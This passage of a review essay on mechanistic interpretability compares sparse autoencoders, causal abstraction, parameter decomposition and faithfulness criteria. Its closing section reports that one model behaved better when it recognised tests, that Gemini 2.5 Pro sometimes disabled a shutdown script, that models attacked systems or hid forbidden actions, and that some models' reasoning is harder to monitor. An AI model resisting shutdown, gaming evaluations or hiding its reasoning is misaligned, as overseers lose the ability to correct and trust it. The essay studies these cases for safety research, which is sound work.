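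The soft-frozen dictionaries are less random than they sound, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Fully random directions are a stricter comparison. They scored only 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, against 0.72–0.74 for trained dictionaries. But in one setting, a single latent from a dictionary with random directions detected a known concept as accurately as one from a trained dictionary 70% of the time. With over 70,000 latents, one will probably match by luck.

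The frontier test distinguishes these dictionaries from a trained one. With 160 active latents, a trained JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79%, one with a random decoder 58%, and one with a random encoder 60%. Including the bits needed to describe the dictionary's directions would probably not change the comparison with the random dictionaries. Random directions take almost no space to describe, because a short program can generate them, while the trained directions take about 1.2 billion bits at 7 bits per number. Spread over the 500 million training tokens, that is only 2.4 bits per token, fewer than the bits needed to encode one active latent. A trained dictionary with 159 active latents would therefore probably give a shorter total description than a random one with 160, and be far more accurate.

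### Why a coarser view doesn't help

The frontier test can compare two dictionaries for the same network, but Heap and colleagues' dictionaries describe different networks, so their results raise a different question about what the explanation is supposed to explain.

In the three-bit example, the activation is 16a + 4b + c and the output is c. Suppose that a and b come straight from the input, so an untrained network has them too, and that training adds only c. Reporting a removes 94% of the squared error in both networks, so it is a good coarse description of either activation. As an explanation of what the network learned, however, it uses one bit and removes none of the error, and an empty explanation does equally well with zero bits. Reporting a therefore fails the frontier test for that target at every value of λ.

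A coarse explanation of a learned mechanism leaves out some details, but it should still fit worse when the mechanism is absent. If it fits an untrained network equally well, the fit must come from something the trained and untrained networks share.

This argument applies directly when the same explanation fits both networks. Heap and colleagues showed something weaker, because the dictionaries for trained and random networks had similar scores but different latents. A high score therefore isn't evidence of a learned concept, but, as they say, this doesn't show that the latents in the trained model's dictionary are false.

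The paper also considers the reply that a random network still computes something, and that an SAE's dictionary may describe that computation correctly. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, written x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A random layer multiplies x by a matrix W to give WDz, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same z. An SAE may therefore recover real regularities in the text from a network that has learned nothing. In the control, the scores collapsed once words no longer had consistent representations, which supports this reply.

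The data can't be the only cause, though. In a simulation, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse inputs and unstructured noise through small random networks. The outputs were almost equally easy to describe with a few latents, so the network's architecture seems to add some apparent structure. They leave open how much the data and the architecture each contribute in language models.

A latent for "papers" in a random network can thus accurately describe how the network responds to a word, but it is a mistake to present it as something the model learned.

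### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal methods should be harder to fool because they test what happens when researchers change the network. In the usual test, like the swap between sums and months in Llama, researchers copy the part of an activation that holds one of an algorithm's variables into another run and check the output against the algorithm's prediction. Variables rarely line up with single neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. The map is usually a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require this.

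*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations, and that every output can be reached from every layer.

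The reason is roughly that a complex enough map can identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and turn the result of any swap into an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The network then only has to carry the input to the map and the answer from the map to the output.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments covered networks that couldn't solve the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, with equal items in both pairs or unequal items in both. With the most complex map, over 80% of swaps in an untrained three-layer network had the predicted result, compared with about 50% for guessing.

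The other task was indirect object identification (IOI). The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". With a map made of eight nonlinear layers, the swaps worked in 100% of cases on randomly initialised Pythia models. These models therefore implemented the algorithm by the measure researchers normally use, even though they had not been trained.

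The maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing on new names is a useful check, because a map that had found a general variable for word order should have kept working. However, the theorem doesn't rule out maps that pass this check, since it doesn't cover how well a map learned from limited data will generalise.

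### Charging for the map

A defender of the single-parameter claim can reasonably reply that an explanation consists of both the algorithm and the map, so its rate should include the length of both. If the map contained the algorithm, the explanation would be longer than the algorithm alone and would seem too long for what it explains.

Some of the results fit this reply. As a Pythia model's ordinary training progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy on IOI, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model. If the maps are simple enough, they are more accurate on trained networks than on random ones.

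Nobody seems to have turned this into a working method for alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, which in effect means that nobody knows how to set λ. They note that researchers never settled the same argument about complex probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for a probe's ability to memorise, Pimentel and others (2020) plotted accuracy against complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) applied the compression reply to probes by training them to minimise description length.

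Another approach is to limit what the map can do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never increase a vector's norm (its geometric length). This rules out the maps with eight nonlinear layers, but it sets a fixed limit instead of a penalty that grows with the length of the map's description.

Evidence in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that even an accurate count of the map's length would not be enough. The paper used a rotation followed by a two-by-two matrix, which adds 28 bits at 7 bits per number. An ordinary rotation uses the same direction to read a variable from the activation and to change the output. The matrix lets the map read along one direction and write along another, even if the network never connects the two.

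In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues found a map that seemed to show the gender of a subject controlling whether the verb is singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. Under this rule, "the woman next to the counter" might continue with "are". The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that affects verbs, and the map connected them. They call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create such features whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

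A more worrying example is the carry in two-digit addition, which a benchmark had proposed as a variable that models might use. If Llama 3.1 8B is adding 27 and 64, and researchers replace its carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably in Llama, but the slightly larger maps could. Yet ablating the two dimensions the map had found only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model doesn't need this carry to add.

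The carry explanation is short and accurate when judged only by swaps, so the frontier test gives no grounds for rejecting it. It looks poor only when the target includes what happens under ablation.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Since Méloux and colleagues regard explanations as statistical estimates, they want researchers to report them as carefully as the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer about the network, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

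L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over the chosen questions q,

where D measures the difference between two answers. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For an alignment map, it would be what happens after a swap.

L is distortion with the fidelity target stated explicitly. The resolution parameter λ affects only which explanations are worth considering, since a high λ rules out long ones. Lowering λ helps if every short explanation fits badly. It can't correct for too little data, or for claiming that the network computes a concept after measuring only whether a probe can read it. Lowering λ may also increase the number of incompatible explanations that fit equally well, as Sutter and colleagues' complex maps did.

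Researchers would then compare the result with a null model, a network that lacks the proposed mechanism but is otherwise similar. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests what the layers add, and using a partly trained network can show when a structure appeared. Researchers would also report their uncertainty, and if several circuits fit equally well, they would report all of them.

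Twenty random networks are enough for the test to reach p = 1/21, just below 0.05, and the original model doesn't need retraining. Méloux and colleagues demonstrate the full test only on probes, though they cite Shi and others (2024), who developed hypothesis tests for circuits. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and they describe beating a random network as a low bar.

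The carry in Llama shows why outperforming a network with random weights is a low standard for an explanation. The direction that changes the tens digit presumably exists because Llama learned to add, so a comparison with random weights might well have made the carry explanation look better. Detecting the problem required a specific alternative, that the map had joined two unrelated directions, and an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and predict which quantities should and shouldn't change when they disturb it.

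## General proposals for reconciling the methods

Researchers have proposed several general frameworks for relating one explanation of a network to another. If the level of detail were the only choice a user had to make in one of these frameworks, a single resolution parameter would plausibly explain the disagreements between methods. The choices a user must make in each framework are therefore worth counting.

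### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind the swaps that located the sum in Llama and produced the doubtful carry. Geiger and others (2025) use it as a foundation for interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. The theory compares a detailed causal model, such as a network, with a simpler one, such as an algorithm. A map τ converts each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and each intervention i on the network has a counterpart ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is a valid abstraction if

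τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i), for every permitted intervention i.

Changing the network and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and then changing the summary.

Suppose a network has three neurons that copy its inputs, a, b and c, and an output that adds them. One valid abstraction adds all three numbers in a single step. A more detailed one computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test the second, we can run the network on 2, 3 and 4 but replace the values of the first two neurons with those from a run on 5, 1 and 8. The network then adds 5, 1 and 4 to get 10. The corresponding change in the two-step abstraction sets S to 6, and adding 4 also gives 10. The results match for any other pair of runs, so both abstractions are valid. Removing S from the two-step abstraction gives the one-step abstraction, so the two also pass the refinement test.

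The theory rules out some claims, such as the claim that the first neuron alone holds S. Copying only that neuron gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, but the algorithm predicts 10.

But an algorithm that computes T = b + c and then adds a is also valid. Copying the last two neurons gives 2 + 1 + 8 = 11, as this algorithm predicts. The versions with S and T have the same number of steps and are equally accurate, but neither is a coarser form of the other. Valid abstractions can form a chain from fine to coarse, because an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the network. But one network can have many chains, and a resolution parameter can only specify a position on a chain.

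Neither S nor T exists in this network before the output, because the neurons hold the three inputs separately and the map adds them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also relies on the map doing the computation, but it allows arbitrarily complex maps, while here a simple sum is enough.

Geiger and others describe circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation swaps in terms of causal abstraction. This makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't determine which results to accept when they disagree. A researcher still has to supply a candidate algorithm, a set of permitted maps between the network and the algorithm, a set of interventions and a set of inputs. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the researcher also needs a measure of error.

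### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that causal abstraction assumes researchers already have a candidate algorithm and know where to look for its parts. Their own framework is meant for finding those parts.

One proposal separates a model's wiring diagram from the functions its components compute. An interpretation gives each component an explanation in human terms. The explanation must be the same whether one starts from the component's place in the diagram or from the function it computes, so two components that compute the same function must have the same explanation.

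To measure faithfulness, they ask how well someone could reconstruct each component from its explanation. If f is the component's function and f* is the reconstruction, the requirement is

d(f, f*) ≤ ε, for every component f,

where d measures the difference between two functions and ε is the tolerance. This is stricter than Rao's definition, which only compares outputs. Two circuits that reach the same answer through different heads count as different explanations here.

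A tolerance for each component doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for the whole model. Suppose ten components run in sequence, each doubles any error in its input, and each explanation adds an error of up to 0.01. The error at the output can then reach 10.23. Someone who cares about the output therefore needs a second tolerance for overall behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues include such a tolerance when they replace one decomposition with another.

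They split the length of an explanation into two costs:

L = L_rep + L_int.

The representation term, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and each component's function. The interpretation term, L_int, is the number needed to relate those functions to ideas the reader understands. Their total is provably at least as long as the shortest possible version of the explanation, so researchers can minimise the total without first finding that version.

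Compressive refinement reduces the number of bits needed to describe a model's parts by breaking the model into simpler ones without changing what it does. For example, suppose a component multiplies its input by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, so its outputs vary in only ten directions. Two smaller matrices in sequence can do the same job, the first reducing the input to ten numbers and the second expanding them to 1,000. At 7 bits per number, the description shrinks from 7 million bits to 140,000, plus a little for the added connection between the matrices.

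The ten numbers in the middle can use any coordinates, though. If the first matrix mixes them and the second undoes the mixing, the function and the number of weights stay the same. The size of the matrices therefore doesn't show which ten concepts pass through this bottleneck. Identifying them requires a code that gives some coordinates, such as those with many zeros, shorter descriptions than others.

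A shorter description of the model can also be harder to understand. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a refinement is acceptable only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. For example, a refinement that saves 500 bits of representation but adds 800 bits of interpretation makes the explanation worse.

Nobody has a general way to measure the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code in which a model with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion, but only because choosing such a code already assumes the link between brevity and understanding. They connect this assumption to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model, though none of their proofs depend on the conjecture.

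They also cite a theorem that networks of polynomial size can approximate any function built from a polynomial number of simple pieces, including every function a computer can calculate efficiently. This makes it more plausible that a compact wiring diagram exists, but it doesn't show that a trained network follows that diagram internally. A diagram of polynomial size can also still be far too large for a person to read.

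This framework comes closer than causal abstraction to having a single parameter. Gauderis and colleagues treat interpretation as a rate-distortion problem, in which the user sets a tolerance, ε, and looks for the shortest explanation that meets it. But the user also chooses the distortion measure d, the code and the intended reader. The choice of d covers several of the causes of conflict described earlier. If d measures differences on ordinary inputs, the explanation has to match what the model normally does, but if d measures them under interventions, the explanation has to match causes and effects. Two researchers who use the same ε but different versions of d could therefore still disagree.

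### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition turns a similar idea into a training procedure. Braun and others (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the full list of weights, they look for components such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component can include weights from several layers. Training minimises a sum of three terms, which are roughly:

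error in the total weights + α × error in the output when only a few components are active + β × complexity of the active components.

The aim is to describe what the network does on each input with as few components as possible, each as simple as possible. The active components can change with the input, and a component is simpler if its matrices have lower rank.

The method can settle some questions that compressing the weights alone leaves open. Suppose a layer copies two concepts, A and B, each either 1 or 0. It could have one component for A and another for B, or one component that passes on A + B and another that passes on A − B. In both cases the components have rank one and add up to the same matrix. The method should select whichever pair needs fewer active components on average.

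As in the earlier example of latents and neurons as two coordinate systems, that is the first pair when A and B are rare and independent, and the second pair when they usually occur together. The units the procedure produces therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and others, 2025) introduces a simpler version in which each piece is a rank-one matrix in one layer. A small extra network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input. Training reduces the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. A set of pieces therefore has to work under many partial ablations, so one lucky ablation is less likely to produce a convincing result. Researchers still have to group the pieces into larger mechanisms, and deciding when to stop grouping is a choice of resolution.

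The main tests in both papers used small artificial networks with known mechanisms. The user also has to choose the weights α and β separately, because the number of active components and their rank are only proxies for bits. If every term measured bits exactly, the theory would determine the relative weight of the second and third terms, at least for a given accuracy.

### Borrowing scale from physics

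Physicists have a well-developed theory of resolution called renormalisation. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for neural networks based on this theory. The paper doesn't claim that networks strictly obey the physics.

A standard example is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. To coarse-grain the grid, one can divide it into blocks of nine and replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the nine did. One then rescales the description so that it predicts the same large-scale measurements, and repeats the process.

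Each coarse-graining step changes the strengths of the interactions in the description. An interaction is relevant if it grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. If two interactions start at strength 1, and one doubles at each step while the other halves, their strengths after five steps are 32 and 1/32. A description at that scale can usually omit the second interaction, however important it was among the original magnets. The finest scale that a description covers is called its cutoff.

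Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff in neural networks. An implicit cutoff comes from training, because a network with limited data and capacity learns only some of the structure in its data. Researchers impose an explicit cutoff when they choose the width of a sparse dictionary, the number of clusters or the share of variance to explain. The explicit cutoff can be coarser than the implicit one but shouldn't be finer, because the network has learned no structure below the implicit cutoff.

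The single car neuron in Cammarata's small image model is an example of the implicit kind. A dictionary that separated the cars into makes might describe patterns in the pictures that the neuron doesn't respond to. Model size isn't the only thing that affects what a researcher can interpret. In an older image model, Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

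Greenspan and colleagues think the scale is "likely more complicated than a single hyperparameter". Dictionary width looks like an obvious candidate because latents can split as the dictionary grows. In their example, a latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But they think settings such as width help to select a broad regime without defining a direction along which to coarse-grain.

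Physicists can group neighbouring magnets because nearby magnets interact most strongly, but networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. In a network, "nearby" could refer to adjacent words, similar meanings or similar activations, and grouping the wrong things could produce a coarse description that is harder to understand than the original. A language model also seems to handle several scales at once. It tracks the topic and the speaker over long passages, and grammar from word to word.

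Greenspan and colleagues say that a single natural scale, if one exists, would probably combine several scales that researchers can already track. Their candidates are the eigenvalues that rank patterns in a network's behaviour by strength, the noise level in image generators that work by removing noise, the length of text a feature covers, and some summary of how representations change from layer to layer.

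Combining measures of resolution, such as variance and the length of text a feature covers, into one number is useful only if they tend to rank features in the same order. Massive activations suggest that they may not. Their direction comes first in a coarse description if features are ranked by variance. But a massive activation is a spike at a single token, so the document's topic should rank well above it by length of text. A formula could still combine the two rankings, but its weights would be additional parameters.

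Physicists often reach the same large-scale theory by different routes, which is the strongest support for the single-parameter claim. If networks behave similarly, methods that disagree about details should agree more as their explanations become coarser. The two accounts of how models get from Dallas to Austin fit this prediction, since different units led to the same six groups. Li and Subramani's circuits fit it only weakly, because the two methods overlapped only slightly more on heads and blocks than on neurons, and some increase is likely by chance when there are fewer units to choose from.

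Greenspan and colleagues also want guarantees about what a coarse description leaves out. Average error gives no such guarantee. If a hidden trigger changes a model's output by 1 unit on one input in 10,000, an explanation that ignores the trigger has a mean squared error of only 0.0001 from that cause, but its worst error is 1. A user looking for rare misbehaviour needs a limit on the worst error. Measuring distortion this way can lead to a different choice of explanation at the same length.

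The four proposals leave their users with these choices:

| Proposal | Closest thing to a resolution parameter | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Number of variables in the algorithm | Candidate algorithm, permitted maps, interventions, inputs, measure of error |
| Compositional interpretability | Tolerance ε | Measure of difference d, code, reader |
| Parameter decomposition | Penalty on complexity | Penalty on output error, inputs, form of the components |
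| Scale-aware interpretability | Cutoff | Which scale to use, what counts as nearby, what counts as relevant |

The number of entries in the last column is not very informative, because one entry, d, includes both the fidelity target and the inputs. Still, every proposal leaves more than one choice to make, and each needs a way to decide which errors matter.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

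Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied how much depends on that decision. They considered explanations of single predictions that either score the input features or pick out a few of them as reasons. Two common criteria for a set of reasons R are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), and comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R),

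where s is the model's score for the output it gave. A low value is better for sufficiency, because it means the reasons alone support the output. For comprehensiveness a high value is better, because it means the output depends on them.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a simple lending model refuses a loan if the applicant has both a low income and high debts, or both missed payments and a short credit history. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. One applicant has all four problems.

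| Reasons given | Score with only these reasons | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income and missed payments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations give two reasons, so they have the same rate. The first has no distortion when measured by sufficiency and the worst possible distortion when measured by comprehensiveness. The reverse is true of the second.

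Infidelity, a third criterion, compares the scores an explanation gives to features with the change in output when those features change. Removing any one of the four problems leaves the refusal in place. If the test removes only one problem at a time, the explanation with scores closer to zero does better on infidelity, regardless of which problems it ranks first.

These reversals make it hard to draw a frontier with a single fidelity axis. Either explanation can be on the frontier or far from it, depending on the fidelity criterion, and λ can't change this because it only sets how heavily length is penalized. A weighted average of the criteria would give one axis, but the weight would be a second parameter, like the weight between the activation and the output in the three-bit example.

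Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things, so better measurement alone would not reconcile them. They rewrote eight criteria in a common three-part form: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Each rewritten criterion ranks explanations exactly as the original does, so the remaining differences lie in what the criteria measure. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate, but a bare list of reasons leaves it unclear whether the claim is that those reasons were enough for the output or that the output depended on them.

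Their common form covers only tests that change the input and look at the output. It leaves out tests of the model's internal computation, where a deeper disagreement about what makes an explanation accurate might arise. They also don't study circuits, but circuit researchers face a similar choice between faithfulness and completeness, since a circuit with only one of the redundant units h₁ and h₂ is faithful but incomplete.

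The setting can narrow the choice of method. In the United States, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out a principal one. It doesn't require a particular method for finding them, and the two it gives as examples can give different answers, because one compares the applicant with people who just passed and the other with all applicants. For example, an applicant might get 20 points for income and 30 for debts. The larger shortfall is in income when the comparison is with people who just passed, if they average 40 and 45, but in debts when it is with all applicants, if they average 25 and 42.

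Shanklin and colleagues also examined a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score, then reports the factors with the largest shares. In the lending example, each of the four problems gets a quarter of the difference if the approved applicant has none of them. The procedure therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two explanations, even though they would give the applicant quite different information.

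### The case for pluralism

Explanatory pluralists accept that explanations may have no common measure. They hold that an explanation answers a question, and that different questions about the same system can require different explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a position paper, brings similar ideas from the philosophy of science into interpretability.

In the lending model, an explanation halfway between the two would serve neither the applicant nor the auditor well. The applicant wants to know what to fix and needs the second explanation, because raising their income and catching up on missed payments would remove one condition from each pair and reverse the decision. Raising their income and paying off debts would leave the refusal in place. An auditor who wants to know which combinations lead to refusal needs the first explanation, because low income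 and high debts together are enough for a refusal.

Both explanations follow from the model's full rule, as a defender of the single-parameter claim could point out, so they summarize the same detailed account and neither need be wrong. But the parameter sets only how short the summary should be, and which two reasons to keep depends on who is asking.

Pluralism also fits cases where neither explanation is finer than the other, such as the algorithms with S and T or the two coordinate systems for A and B. Under pluralism, researchers can accept both explanations without first finding a common scale.

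Pluralism can excuse bad explanations. Anyone whose explanation fails a test could reply that it was meant to answer a different question. Someone could use this reply to keep defending the claim that GPT-2 small confuses "the keys" with cryptographic keys. Disagreement can also come from unreliable analysis. Méloux and colleagues mention a neuroscience study in which research groups reached different results from the same data and the same question, so a difference in questions can't excuse their disagreement.

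Pluralists can avoid much of this danger by requiring researchers to state the question before they test the answer, much as Méloux and colleagues do when they treat explanations as statistical estimates. Two explanations that predict different results for the same experiment then can't both be right. Under this requirement, pluralists can accept the carry in Llama as a claim about activation swaps, but experiments could still refute it as an account of how the model adds.

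Pluralism leaves more open than any of the other proposals, because the user must choose a question for each explanation and there is no fixed list of questions. This is a drawback for anyone hoping for a simple theory.

### What the laboratories are doing

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks, so a general theory of explanation is less urgent for them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. It now starts from a practical safety goal and picks a proxy task, which can be measured on current models and should show progress towards that goal.

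Their main regret is spending much of 2024 improving the frontier between reconstruction error and sparsity in sparse autoencoders. They believe they would have progressed faster by testing dictionaries on proxy tasks. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they couldn't infer from a somewhat lower error what a dictionary was good for. The frontier test has the same limitation, because a dictionary on the frontier may still be useless for a given purpose.

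Nanda and colleagues found dictionaries most useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model. They recommend building a dataset for anything researchers already know they want to study. Their choice of method therefore depends much more on what the user already knows than on the level of detail.

One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a direction associated with it from the model's activations, a form of steering, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders didn't do better than this simple method. The result is good evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain much about how the model recognises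 them.

Another investigation needed no access to the model's internals. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Many different circuits would be compatible with this explanation, and the team didn't need to choose between them.

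A proxy task supplies the fidelity target that the general theories leave to the user, but that target can be the wrong one. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly plan to lie, but miss real strategic deception. Success on one task also doesn't show that an explanation is better in general.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), the team gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of networks through their components and interactions. It now also studies how models think "at different levels of abstraction". This is compatible with a resolution parameter, but the plan doesn't require the levels to nest or lie along one scale.

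Written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The approach that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem could therefore become less reliable, which makes methods that read activations more important.

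The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. Investigators might answer the first question by using a probe or a dictionary to read the model's activations. To answer the second, they have to change the situation and see whether the model acts differently. Even a single incident can therefore require explanations with different fidelity targets.
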